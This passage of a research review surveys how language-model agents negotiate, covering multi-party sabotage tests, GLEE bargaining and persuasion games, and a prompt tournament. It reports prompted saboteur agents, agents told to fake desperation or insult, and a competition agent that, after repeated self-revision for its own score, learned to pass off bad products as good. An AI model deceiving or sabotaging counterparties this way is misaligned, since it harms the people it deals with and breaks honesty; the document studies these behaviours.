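García and colleagues also tested whether the negotiation was necessary by having Eventix propose a final deal from the project description alone. GPT-4o mini succeeded in nine of ten games, compared with eight of ten when all six parties talked. The description makes many preferences obvious, such as the environmentalists' opposition to permanent damage. García and colleagues conclude that the game doesn't measure communication or negotiation, but their results are mixed. With the full set of reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini succeeded in only three of ten games alone and seven of ten with the others, while Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in every game either way. The conversation seems to help some models under some prompts, but ten games are too few to show how much.

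Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, cite the 2026 reproduction as a warning about comparing results across models and configurations. They study agents that negotiate using two connection standards, A2A for communicating with each other and MCP for reaching tools and data. They also tried a task in which three agents had six rounds to agree on exactly how to divide five jobs. Only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. They suspect that the strict message format and the small model both contributed to the failures, but they kept no transcripts to check.

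The original test is also limited because all its games concern construction projects. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) draws on real negotiations instead.

### One greedy party

Abdelnabi and colleagues next told one or two of the GPT-4 agents to get as many points as possible while still aiming for a deal. In other games, they told one agent to sabotage the negotiation. The other agents didn't know about these instructions.

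| Parties with different instructions | Final deal passes |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Governor and union greedy | 65% |
| Green Alliance greedy | 57% |
| Eventix greedy | 27% |
| One saboteur, choosing its own victim | 63% |
| One saboteur, with an assigned victim | 58% |

Greed did the most damage when it came from Eventix, because Eventix writes the final deal. A greedy Green Alliance could only persuade the others, but in two of the published examples the group agreed to the onshore site and improved environment it wanted, which gave it the full 100 points. Eventix then had to find its own points elsewhere. In one game, it reached exactly its minimum of 55 by asking for a larger grant and lower compensation, but that deal gave the Ministry only 54 points, well below its minimum of 65. In the other, Eventix proposed a deal worth 49 points to itself and counted on the bonus for unanimity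 to make up the difference.

Greed can still benefit the Green Alliance, the greedy party, because it gets 50 points even when no deal passes. Suppose it gets 100 points whenever a deal passes. At a 57 per cent success rate, it averages 0.57 × 100 + 0.43 × 50 = 78.5 points. If it compromises and gets 70 points from each deal, it averages about 66 at an 81 per cent success rate. The 100 and the 70 are assumptions, since Abdelnabi and colleagues show the parties' scores only in graphs. They illustrate how one party can gain while the group reaches about 30 per cent fewer deals.

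García and colleagues found an even larger effect. With one greedy party, GPT-4o mini's successes fell from seven in ten games to none, and Qwen 2.5 32B's fell from ten to three.

### One saboteur

According to its prompt, the saboteur would score more without a deal than with any deal. The prompt also suggested isolating one party by pushing for terms that this party would oppose but others might support. When the saboteur chose its own victim, some of the other agents noted in their private reasoning that its proposals were out of line, and they often stayed with the majority. The sabotage was more effective when the saboteur was assigned a victim, especially if its proposals suited Eventix and the Ministry. The victim then scored less in the final deals.

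The drop from 81 per cent to 63 or 58 may overstate the damage from the saboteur's messages. In the ordinary game, any one party without a veto can miss its minimum and the deal still passes. No deal can satisfy the saboteur, so the other five parties must all reach their minimums. Even a silent saboteur would therefore make the game harder. A fairer comparison would count how often the final deal in ordinary games satisfied those same five parties.

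The reproductions got different results on sabotage. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues confirm that both greedy and adversarial agents hurt the group. García and colleagues ran ten games in each condition. GPT-4o mini succeeded in seven ordinary games, nine with a saboteur that chose its own victim, and seven with a saboteur that was assigned one. Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in ten, ten and nine. García and colleagues suggest that Eventix paid little attention to the other players, so a saboteur would have little influence.

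These experiments show how vulnerable a group is once it includes a saboteur. They are not evidence that a model would sabotage a negotiation on its own initiative, because the prompt supplied both the goal and the method. GPT-3.5 was a poor saboteur, but probably because it had difficulty following a complicated instruction, not because it is more cooperative. The vulnerability still matters, since a company could give its agent the same instruction. To study a model's own inclination, a researcher could give it a score sheet on which it scores highest if the parties reach no deal, without mentioning sabotage. The researcher could then see whether the model openly declines to agree or invents objections to hide its reason.

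### Newer models with real votes

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) replaced the automatic check with votes by the agents. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each. They take turns proposing a complete deal, and the game ends when a deal gets four of the five votes. The proposer's vote counts as a yes. One party secretly wants no agreement and must give public reasons that fit its cover role.

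The table gives baseline results for four of the smaller, faster models, two of which were also tested without their private reasoning mode. The last column is the share of agreements in which at least one party accepted less than its minimum.

| Model | Games with an agreement | Agreements below a party's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
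| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning had the highest agreement rate, but in about two-thirds of its agreements, at least one player voted for a deal that was worse for them than no deal. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement almost as often and hardly ever made this mistake.

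The same parties met repeatedly over new projects. After each game, agents in some versions rated how far they trusted each of the others on a scale from 0 to 1, and these ratings were all they carried into the next game. In one method, the agent counts cooperative actions P and obstructive actions N, with older evidence given less weight, and the software computes trust as

(P + 1) / (P + N + 2)

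A stranger's rating starts at 0.5, and a party with one cooperative and three obstructive actions falls to 0.33. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't significantly increase agreement. Agreement rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the prompt also explained how to use the ratings. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing what the other side values and using that knowledge.

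### Several traders in one economy

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) tests whether models can create value with many partners over a longer game. Each player owns machines that turn some resources into more valuable ones, but lacks some of the inputs. Players talk freely and make binding trades, then run their machines, then bid in sealed auctions for new machines and other lasting assets. A player's score is the value of its holdings at the end.

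When every player in a game was a copy of the same model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview earned the most, and GPT-4o mini earned far less. A 20-game tournament between different models produced a related but not identical ranking. Feng and colleagues describe the agents as polite but passive bargainers. In one game, several players wanted a scarce token, and its owner accepted the first reasonable offer without asking the others to bid. Agents also tended to make sensible decisions each turn but bought too few productive assets early, which left them with little to sell later.

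The evidence that agents misjudge prices is weaker. GPT-4o mini traded three units of industry, with a listed value of 3, for one ship with a listed value of 1. But ships are also the currency for the auctions, so a player who needs to win a bid may have good reason to give more than the listed value for one. Feng and colleagues also count a DeepSeek agent's sale of a ship for goods worth 2 as a valuation error, though the agent made a profit by the listed values. They selected these examples from game records and don't report how often such trades occurred. Their game also has no non-binding promises, so players can't break them as they do in Diplomacy.

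*Cattle Trade* (Müller, 2026) tests language models in a game that combines auctions, bluffing and bargaining over 50 to 60 turns. Two programs that follow hand-written rules beat most of the models. Some models bid too much, bid against themselves or started trades when they had no money left.

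## GLEE: dividing money, haggling and persuading under controlled conditions

When a model does badly in the Aberdeen negotiation or in Cattle Trade, it is hard to tell whether it misjudged the other players, miscalculated or had a poor prompt. Shapira and colleagues used much smaller games in GLEE. They took three two-player games that economists had already analysed, let the players add free text, and varied the conditions systematically. For many of these conditions, theory gives the result that perfectly rational players would reach, so researchers can compare the models' results with it.

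In the division game, two players split a sum of money. In the haggling game, a seller and a buyer try to agree on a price. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows a product's quality advises a buyer who doesn't.

| | Division | Haggling | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 rounds, or very many and unknown | 1 or 10 rounds, or very many and unknown | 20 rounds |
| What a player may not know | How fast the money loses value for the other | The other's reservation price | What a good product is worth to the buyer |
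| Messages | Offers only, or offers with text | Offers only, or offers with text | A yes-or-no signal, or free text |
| Combinations of settings | 384 | 576 | 360 |

### Dividing a sum that loses value

Alice proposes a split, and Bob accepts it or makes the next proposal. After each rejection, the money is worth less to both players. Each player has a discount factor, d. If d is 0.9, a dollar received one round later is worth 90 cents now. The prompts describe this loss of value as inflation. If the players never agree, both get nothing.

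Suppose Alice's factor d1 is 0.9, Bob's factor d2 is 0.8, and there is no time limit. Let x be the share Alice can get when she proposes, and y the share Bob can get when he proposes. If Bob rejects her offer, he gets y a round later, which is worth 0.8y to him now. Alice therefore has to offer him 0.8y and can keep the rest, so x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

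x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71

Alice asks for 71 per cent and Bob accepts at once, so the delay that gives her bargaining power never happens. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that this is the only outcome in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's at every point in the game, including points they never reach. Most of Alice's advantage comes from Bob's impatience. If his discount factor were 0.9, like hers, she would get only 53 per cent, and the 3 points above an even split would come from proposing first.

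With a time limit, whoever makes the last offer can demand everything, and the players can reason backwards from there. If there are two rounds, Bob makes the last offer. Getting the whole sum in the second round is worth the same to him as getting 80 per cent in the first, so Alice must offer him 80 per cent in the first round. If there are three rounds, Alice makes the last offer, and Bob has to offer her 90 per cent in the second round. His remaining 10 per cent is worth 8 per cent to him in the first round, so Alice offers him 8 per cent and keeps 92.

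| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 12 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's share | 100% | 20% | 92% | 34% | 77% | 61% | 71% |

GLEE's 12-round limit still lowers Alice's share by 10 percentage points. When both players are patient, with discount factors of 0.95 each, the limit lowers her share even more, from 51 per cent to 24 per cent.

In the sample game that Shapira and colleagues print, both language models depart from the play that backward reasoning recommends. The models, called Alice and Bob, have ten rounds to divide $1,000. Alice loses nothing by waiting, while Bob loses 10 per cent a round. Alice asks for $900, with a message that begins "Let's start fair". Bob rejects this and proposes $500 each, and Alice accepts. By backward reasoning, Alice should have asked for about $410 in the first round. After rejecting her offer, Bob could have asked for $656, because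 he would make the last offer, so his even split cost him more than $150.

GLEE measures efficiency in this game by adding the two discounted shares. Bob's $500 was worth 10 per cent less in round two, so this deal scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Fairness is 1 − 4 × (Alice's share − 0.5)², which gives 1 for an even split, 0.82 for the 71 per cent in the example above, and 0 if one player takes everything. A game without agreement has an efficiency of 0 but a fairness of 1, since both players end up with the same amount.

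### Haggling with and without a surplus

The haggling game is the bicycle sale with alternating offers and no penalty for delay. Each side's reservation price is 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times a fixed amount. The buyer's price is above the seller's in only 6 of the 16 combinations, so a good player often has to recognise that there is no surplus and leave. Either side can leave by trading with an outsider called John at its own reservation price, for a gain of zero.

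In theory, a seller who can only estimate the most the buyer will pay does best to name one price and stick to it, even though she will lose some sales.

Efficiency again depends on whether the good ends up with the side that values it more. Fairness depends on how far the price is from the midpoint between the limits, but the formula divides this distance by the fixed scale rather than by the surplus. Suppose the scale is 100, the seller's limit is 80 and the buyer's is 120. At a price of 120 the seller gets the entire surplus, but the fairness score is still 1 − 4 × 0.2² = 0.84. A very lopsided price can therefore lower the score only slightly.

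### When a buyer should believe the seller

Suppose a product has a one-in-three chance of being good. It is worth 100 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and the price is 50. The seller knows whether the product is good but profits from every sale. One of GLEE's settings uses these proportions.

Without advice, the buyer expects a value of about 33 and doesn't buy. In a single round, advice can't change that. If the buyer bought whenever the seller said "this one is good", she would say it about every product. Her claim would then be true a third of the time, the same odds the buyer started with, so he ignores it. Babbling is the only equilibrium, and nothing sells, not even the good products whose sale would have benefited both sides.

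The result changes if the seller can publicly commit to a rule, like the professor with his recommendation letters. Suppose she promises to recommend every good product and a share q of the bad ones. Out of every three products, she recommends on average one good one and 2q bad ones, so a recommended product is worth 100 / (1 + 2q) to the buyer. This is at least the price of 50 if q is at most one half. She therefore sets q to one half and sells 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of the time. The buyer breaks even on average, because his gains on good products cancel his losses on bad ones.

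In this game, efficiency is the share of good products the buyer buys, and fairness is the share of bad products the buyer declines.

| | Sales | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer ignores the seller | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The seller is honest and the buyer believes her | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| The seller commits to the rule above | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The seller always recommends and the buyer believes her | 1 | 1 | 0 |

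GLEE's sellers can't commit, but they play 20 rounds, and the buyer learns the product's true quality after each one. Suppose the buyer follows the seller's advice until he buys a bad product, and then never buys again. A lie gains the seller one sale now but loses her an average of a third of a sale in every remaining round. With ten rounds left, she would lose more than three sales to gain one. Lying benefits her only when fewer than three rounds remain. A reputation can therefore take the place of a commitment. Shapira and colleagues cite a result by the economists James Best and Daniel Quigley that connects the two mathematically.

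This reasoning has a weakness when the players know which round is last, as they do here. A careful buyer expects the seller to lie in the last round and ignores what she says. The seller then has no reputation to protect in the round before, so the buyer has reason to ignore her there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Trust can survive only if the players don't reason that far, or if the buyer thinks the seller might be honest even when lying would earn her more.

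Half the settings have one buyer who remembers everything. In the other half, a new buyer arrives each round and sees only how often earlier buyers bought and how often they bought something bad.

### What free text changed

Shapira and colleagues had 13 models from 2024 and early 2025 play each other in about 80,000 games, making 587,000 decisions in total. No pair of models played every setting, so simple averages would be misleading. They used linear regression to estimate how much each setting and each player adds to a score when everything else stays the same.

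The next table compares settings that differ only in whether the players could write free text. It gives the smallest and largest changes, in percentage points, based on the researchers' estimates.

| | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Division | +0.6 to +1.9 | +0.9 to +1.7 |
| Haggling | −2.0 to −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.6 |
| Persuasion | −19.0 to −9.0 | −22.0 to −2.2 |

Text helped a little in division and made hardly any difference in haggling. Shapira and colleagues write that it made haggling fairer, but some of their estimates show it became less fair. Text did real damage in persuasion, where buyers missed more good products and also bought more bad ones. Neither greater suspicion nor greater gullibility alone would explain both errors, so the sellers' free-text messages evidently helped buyers less than a bare yes or no in telling good products from bad.

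Shapira and colleagues suggest that language matters less in persuasion, where there is an objective truth, because a seller can build trust through consistent signals and extra words only add noise. They suggest that players need language to coordinate in division and haggling, where there is no such truth. This explanation fits the results for persuasion better than those for haggling, where text added little. Language may also matter less in persuasion because a plain "yes" about a bad product is a clear lie that the buyer can count, while "customers tend to love this one" leaves him less sure what the seller claimed.

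What the players knew about each other had a larger effect on haggling. When both knew the other's reservation price, efficiency rose by 7 to 13 points, as one would expect if private information causes missed sales. In division, the same kind of openness slightly reduced both efficiency and fairness. Shapira and colleagues say this happened only when players could write messages, and suggest that theories built without language may not apply when players can talk. Their estimates don't support this, since knowing the other's discount factor lowered efficiency by 2.2 to 2.9 points without messages and by 1.2 to 1.6 points with them.

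Longer games were better in division. GLEE concludes the same for haggling and persuasion, but in haggling with private limits, ten rounds gave more efficient results than an unknown number of rounds, and the persuasion games were all the same length.

### No best model, and very uneven people

No model did best in every role. o3-mini earned the least when it proposed first in division, but was among the better models when it responded. Results also depended on the opponent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest second player in division, and Mistral Large earned the most against it, despite ranking only 11th of 13 as a first player overall. A company choosing a model to bargain for it would need to know which model the other side has chosen.

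People differed from the models far more than the models differed from each other. Shapira and colleagues had 3,405 people from Mechanical Turk play against Gemini 1.5 Flash, after excluding another 1,247 who failed a check on whether they had read the instructions or remembered the rules. The table gives each player's own gain, in points above or below what Gemini 1.5 Flash would earn in the same role.

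| Role | People | Range of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Division, proposing first | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Division, responding first | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Haggling, seller | −26.6 | 0 to +4.0 |
| Haggling, buyer | −14.5 | 0 to +5.3 |
| Persuasion, seller | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, buyer | +54.8 | 0 to +28.3 |

In each role, people ranked either above or below every model. Shapira and colleagues explain the contrast in the money-division game by anchoring, the pull of the first number mentioned. The model's first offer correlated at 0.63 with its final payoff when it proposed first to a person, compared with 0.18 when a person proposed first to the model. But an offer that the other side accepts at once becomes the final payoff, so the same gap would appear if people accepted first offers more readily than models did. Comparing only the games that went beyond the first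 round would help separate the two explanations.

The people in this study had little at stake, with an average bonus of 15 cents in the sample division and haggling games, and they played against only one model, a cheap one from 2024. *PieArena* (2026) is a better guide to current models and motivated people. In its negotiations, GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and received coaching just before the task. Models that reached similar deals could still differ in how much they deceived, how accurately they calculated and what reputation they earned. *PieArena* doesn't test whether a buyer can judge an informed seller's advice, so the large human lead in persuasion has not been checked in an equally recent study.

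### Models as predictors of what people will do

The same human games can test a language model's knowledge of how people bargain, separately from its skill at bargaining. Developers first train a model to continue text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on good answers and on people's preferences between answers, which produces an aligned model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and an aligned model from the same developer.

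These models predicted people's decisions rather than playing the games themselves. Each received the transcript of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each permitted answer as the next word. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its forecast is 0.54 / 0.90, or a 60 per cent chance that the person accepts. The researchers then calculated how closely each model's forecasts correlated with what people had done, and counted which model in each pair did better. They left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers, and pairs in which neither model predicted people even moderately well.

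They used decisions from GLEE and from two payoff-table games, the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, that people had played for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They also tested two simpler kinds of decision, payoff-table games played only once and choices between two lotteries. The table shows how many comparisons the base model won, then how many the aligned model won.

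| | All rounds | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Haggling | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion, as buyers | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Repeated payoff-table games | 81 to 13 | | |
| One-shot payoff-table games | 14 to 57 | | |
| Lotteries | 28 to 62 | | |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons with aligned models in the repeated games. They also won about five times as often when both received plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had been trained on, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result. Telling the models to predict a selfish or an emotional person made little difference. But aligned models were better at predicting the first round, and they clearly won when people decided only once.

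Shapira and colleagues think that alignment shifts a model's predictions from how people behave towards how people believe one should behave. Raters reward cooperative and reasonable answers, so the model gives less weight to spite, bluffing and revenge. This does little harm to forecasts of a single decision, because people then choose roughly as theory recommends. In the one-shot games, the equilibrium correlated with people's choices at 0.62, and aligned models' forecasts were closer to the equilibrium than those of base models (0.41 against 0.28). After a few rounds, people react to how the other side has treated them, and forecasts that assume cooperative, reasonable behaviour fail. Alignment probably didn't simply damage the models, since they would then have done worse in the one-shot games too.

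The results fit another explanation too. A transcript from round six includes the person's five earlier decisions, and base models are very good at continuing patterns. A base model may predict another rejection because the person has rejected every offer so far, without representing anything about resentment. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of long games produces the advantage. Removing the person's earlier decisions from the transcript while keeping the offers would test this explanation. If base models kept their lead, they would have to represent something about how people respond to treatment.

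The headline ratio also overstates the independent evidence, because all the models predicted the same human decisions and 97 of the 235 comparisons came from one model family, Qwen. Still, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families. This result is a concern for the self-play and simulation methods described earlier, which need a realistic practice partner. An assistant model playing the human in a long negotiation will probably be more reasonable than the people the trained negotiator later meets.

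### The August 2026 competition

The GLEE Competition (2026) ran online from 1 to 29 August and offered US$6,000 in prizes. Entrants' agents played all three games against each other and against people. The leaderboard ranks each account by its best agent and shows the organisers' own language models only for reference.

According to *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026), the software scored an agent by comparing each of its payoffs with those of other players in the same role and setting, then adjusting for the opponent's strength. Before that adjustment, a median payoff gave a rating of 2000, and each percentile above or below it added or subtracted 80 points. The opponent's gain didn't count, so an agent got no credit for increasing the combined payoff.

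*Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent finished first and hardly used a language model during play. Between games, GPT-5.5 studied records of past games and rewrote the agent's program, making 725 revisions in all. The agent's final ratings were 2760 in division, 2762 in haggling and 2262 in persuasion. A rating of 2760 is less than ten percentiles above the middle of the field, though this conversion is rough because the ratings are adjusted for opponents.

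In early versions, a second language model assessed about one in eleven decisions. Its assessment matched the program's decision in all but one case, and the coding agent soon replaced it with fixed rules. In a sample of 1,112 games with the final version, the program made nearly all decisions in under a millisecond, and no language model wrote the messages. One revision made the agent harder to bluff by removing a rule that could lead it to accept an offer because the opponent called it final.

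This success is little evidence of whether talk can sway people or models, because Fu and colleagues didn't test their agent with and without its messages, and many of its opponents were programs. It does show that a player can do very well in these language-based games by focusing on the numbers and ignoring most of the words. The exact ranking is less certain because ratings moved a great deal. The agent's haggling rating fell from 2923 to 1844 at one stage before it recovered.

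The agent became a hard bargainer. In division, it opened by asking for 55 per cent in every position where its opening rule applied. In persuasion, the coding agent first had the seller advise against bad products, then recommend them, then advise against them again. It settled on recommending bad products until the first sale and behaving differently afterwards. A later revision had the seller pass off a bad product as good once the buyer trusted it. The original program contained no such trick, and nobody had to ask for one. It came from repeated revisions to improve a score that counted only the agent's own payoff.

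Srivastava and Aqlan entered a program with no language model, and its account placed 26th of 71. They say the largest mistake in their first version was following the theory of alternating offers too closely. If the opponent would make the last offer, the program opened by asking for less than half, in line with the 24 per cent in the example above. But most opponents didn't reason backwards from the last round, and many would have agreed to an even split, so the program gave away money that other players in the same position kept.

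Their final version still used equilibrium calculations to decide which offers to accept, but based its demands on what other players had actually obtained. They replayed 4,000 of their division games in each of three periods with alternative strategies. Pure equilibrium play lost about 2,000 points per game, equal to 25 percentiles, while always proposing and insisting on an even split lost about 1,100. Much of these estimated losses depends on a model of how opponents would have responded to offers they never received. When the records were enough to determine every response, both strategies lost less, roughly 400 to 700 points. The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* had the same problem in all three games.

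When neither side knew the other's discount factor or the number of rounds, opponents accepted 83 per cent of opening offers of exactly half, but only 61 per cent of offers of 48 per cent. No standard cost-benefit calculation gives so much weight to a difference of 2 percentage points. People and language models both seem to treat half as special, and an agent can exploit this by offering half when a quick deal is worth more than a slightly larger share.

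In persuasion, Srivastava and Aqlan's seller started from the committed seller's rule but lied less often than it allows. When a buyer wouldn't buy without advice, the seller lied only while the buyer's record of good and bad recommendations still justified buying. It stopped protecting its reputation when too few rounds remained for the buyer to punish it. Persuasion was the main agent's best game, which they attribute to many sellers lying and buyers trusting too little. Fu and colleagues' program, when playing as a buyer, classified the seller as lying in about a third of positions. By contrast, Srivastava and Aqlan describe play in the original GLEE dataset as clustering near truthful recommendations. The competition's sellers were designed to win, so the difference probably reflects the scoring more than any change in what language models do by default.

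*How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026), a preregistered study, varies how much the seller lies while keeping the rest of the seller's behaviour fixed. It examines how purchases change with the amount of deception and with repetition within a game, and compares them with what a buyer who updated beliefs correctly would do.

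## The MIT competition: which negotiating tactics win

The program that won the GLEE Competition did not use a language model to write its messages, so its success doesn't show whether begging, flattery or threats would have earned it more. A researcher can test such tactics by keeping the game and the model fixed and changing only the instructions about how to talk. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tried this on a small scale in 2024. In 2025, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did it on a very large scale, with hundreds of competition entrants writing the instructions.

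### Begging and insults

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with three games. In the ultimatum game, one player holds $100 and the two must agree on a split, or both get nothing. The classic version allows a single offer, but here both sides can make counter-offers. In the resource game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with the reverse, and each tries to end up with as many units as possible. In the price game, a seller with a cost of 40 negotiates a sale with a buyer who would pay up to 60.

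Four models played each other, and GPT-4 was the best overall. As a buyer it paid 41 on average, which left the seller 1 of the 20 units of surplus. It played less well in the resource game, where it often offered trades such as ten X for three Y to "diversify". Only the total number of units counted, so such a trade would leave it with seven fewer units.

Bianchi and colleagues then had GPT-4 play itself. They gave only the second player an extra instruction, either to fake desperation and beg, or to be cunning and insult and humiliate the other player. Each pairing played 80 times per game. Faking desperation raised payoffs by as much as 20 per cent. In the ultimatum game, the insulting player got more than half the money in 82 per cent of decisive games, which a second player without the extra instruction almost never did.

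The 82 per cent figure is misleading because it excludes ties, and a failed negotiation counts as a tie because both players get nothing. The insulting player's average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the insults. A player who gets $61 in four games out of five and nothing in the fifth would also average about $49.

Feigning desperation misrepresents the player's circumstances and manipulates the other side by appealing to pity instead of improving the offer. GPT-4 may have conceded because its developers had trained it to help people who say they need help. Gemp and colleagues' solver favoured a submissive tone at first, which fits this explanation. The tactic came from the prompt, as it did for the saboteurs in the Aberdeen game, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would beg without being told to.

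### Anchors and other habits

In 100 price games between copies of GPT-4, the seller's first price and the final price had a correlation of 0.716. Bianchi and colleagues call this anchoring, but differences in the sellers' costs could explain some of it. Costs varied between 20 and 40, and a seller with higher costs has good reason to open and settle higher.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which varied the seller's opening price for a camera and also tried having the buyer open. The table gives average final prices for three Google models as buyers.

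| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

A seller who asked for $30 less at the start got $5 to $15 less at the end, so the opening price itself affects the final price. Oh and colleagues also found an advantage for buyers who make the first offer, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more when it did. These models are all old, but *The Illusion of Rationality* also found strong anchoring in frontier models in 2025.

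GPT-4 also tended to split the difference between the last two offers, even when this made no sense. When Bianchi and colleagues gave a buyer a limit about ten times the seller's cost, it answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. They suspect GPT-4 took negotiation to mean meeting in the middle, and so moved towards the midpoint between the seller's price and its own much higher limit.

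The ultimatum game produced the best evidence that GPT-4 had memorised a rule, apparently without learning the reason for it. In the classic version, with ten units to split, GPT-4 accepted practically any offer above zero, which is the right choice in theory, and it sometimes named the ultimatum game in its private reasoning. Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn at the beginning. The player facing the last offer still had to choose between that offer and nothing, but GPT-4 now rejected low offers, and did so more often the lower they were.

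Weak opponents could also lead GPT-4 to bargain badly. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 a fair split, and GPT-3.5 replied with a trade that the rules didn't allow. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but while doing so raised its offer until it had given away most of the money.

### A tournament of prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT competition, held in February 2025. The entrants came from more than 40 countries, some with expertise in negotiation and others in computing. Each wrote a prompt, and the organisers ran every prompt on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so that differences between the agents came from the instructions.

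A model trained on books about negotiation already has negotiating habits, so the organisers began every agent's instructions by telling it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiating and to rely on the entrant's advice. In pilot tests, this made agents follow the prompts more faithfully. It also means the results provide little evidence about how GPT-4o-mini bargains without these instructions.

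Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table, a case the entrants hadn't seen. After getting feedback, 197 entrants submitted prompts for the final, where agents negotiated the sale of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles. Over the two rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

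The furniture sales are only about price, but the contracts cover several issues, so the two sides can also create value by trading concessions. The organisers recorded whether the agents reached a deal, how much value each claimed for itself, how much the two created together and how many turns they took. They also had each agent fill in a questionnaire, designed for people, about how satisfying the negotiation had been. An agent's satisfaction score is the rating its counterparts gave it.

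Between 63 and 75 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the case. The rate also varied widely with the agent's prompt, from 9 per cent for the worst agent in the table sale to 96 per cent for the best.

### Measuring warmth and dominance

Psychologists often describe how people deal with each other along two dimensions, warmth and dominance. Warmth means being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance means being firm and pressing one's own interests. A person can be high on both or low on both.

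Vaccaro and colleagues measured warmth and dominance in the prompts, not the conversations. They gave GPT-4.5 each prompt with definitions of the two terms and had it rate from 0 to 100 how much the prompt emphasised each. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect). The transcripts suggest that agents acted on their prompts. In the regression estimates, an agent whose prompt scored 100 for warmth expressed thanks about 0.3 more times and asked about 0.4 more questions per message than one whose prompt scored 0.

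To relate the ratings to the results, the researchers fitted the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + ε

Y is an agent's result in one negotiation, such as the money it gained. β₁ is the average change in Y that goes with one more point of warmth when dominance stays the same, and β₂ is the same for dominance. ε is the part of Y that the two ratings don't explain. Because a deal is either reached or not, they used a version of the equation that predicts the probability of a deal.

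The next table multiplies the published estimates by 50, roughly the difference in warmth between a cool prompt and a warm one. Gains are in dollars for the furniture and in points for the contracts. An asterisk marks estimates that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time.

| | Average gain | 50 points more warmth, all negotiations | 50 points more warmth, deals only | 50 points more dominance, all negotiations | 50 points more dominance, deals only |
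|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6* | −$6* | −$1 | +$0.50 |
| Chair | $28 | +$3* | −$1 | +$3* | +$4* |
| Employment | 1,634 | +112* | −33* | +26 | +28* |
| Rental | 1,900 | +226* | −90* | −17 | +10 |

Warm agents usually got slightly worse terms when they reached a deal, but they reached more deals and so gained more overall, by 7 to 16 per cent of the average. For example, an agent that gets 60 points half the time and nothing otherwise averages 30, while one that gets 50 points seven times in ten averages 35.

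Once the two sides had reached a deal, warmth had no clear effect on how much value they created, and dominance slightly reduced it. So warm agents created more value in the contract negotiations for the same reason they earned more points, which is that they walked away less often or gave others less reason to. Vaccaro and colleagues report the extra value as a separate success.

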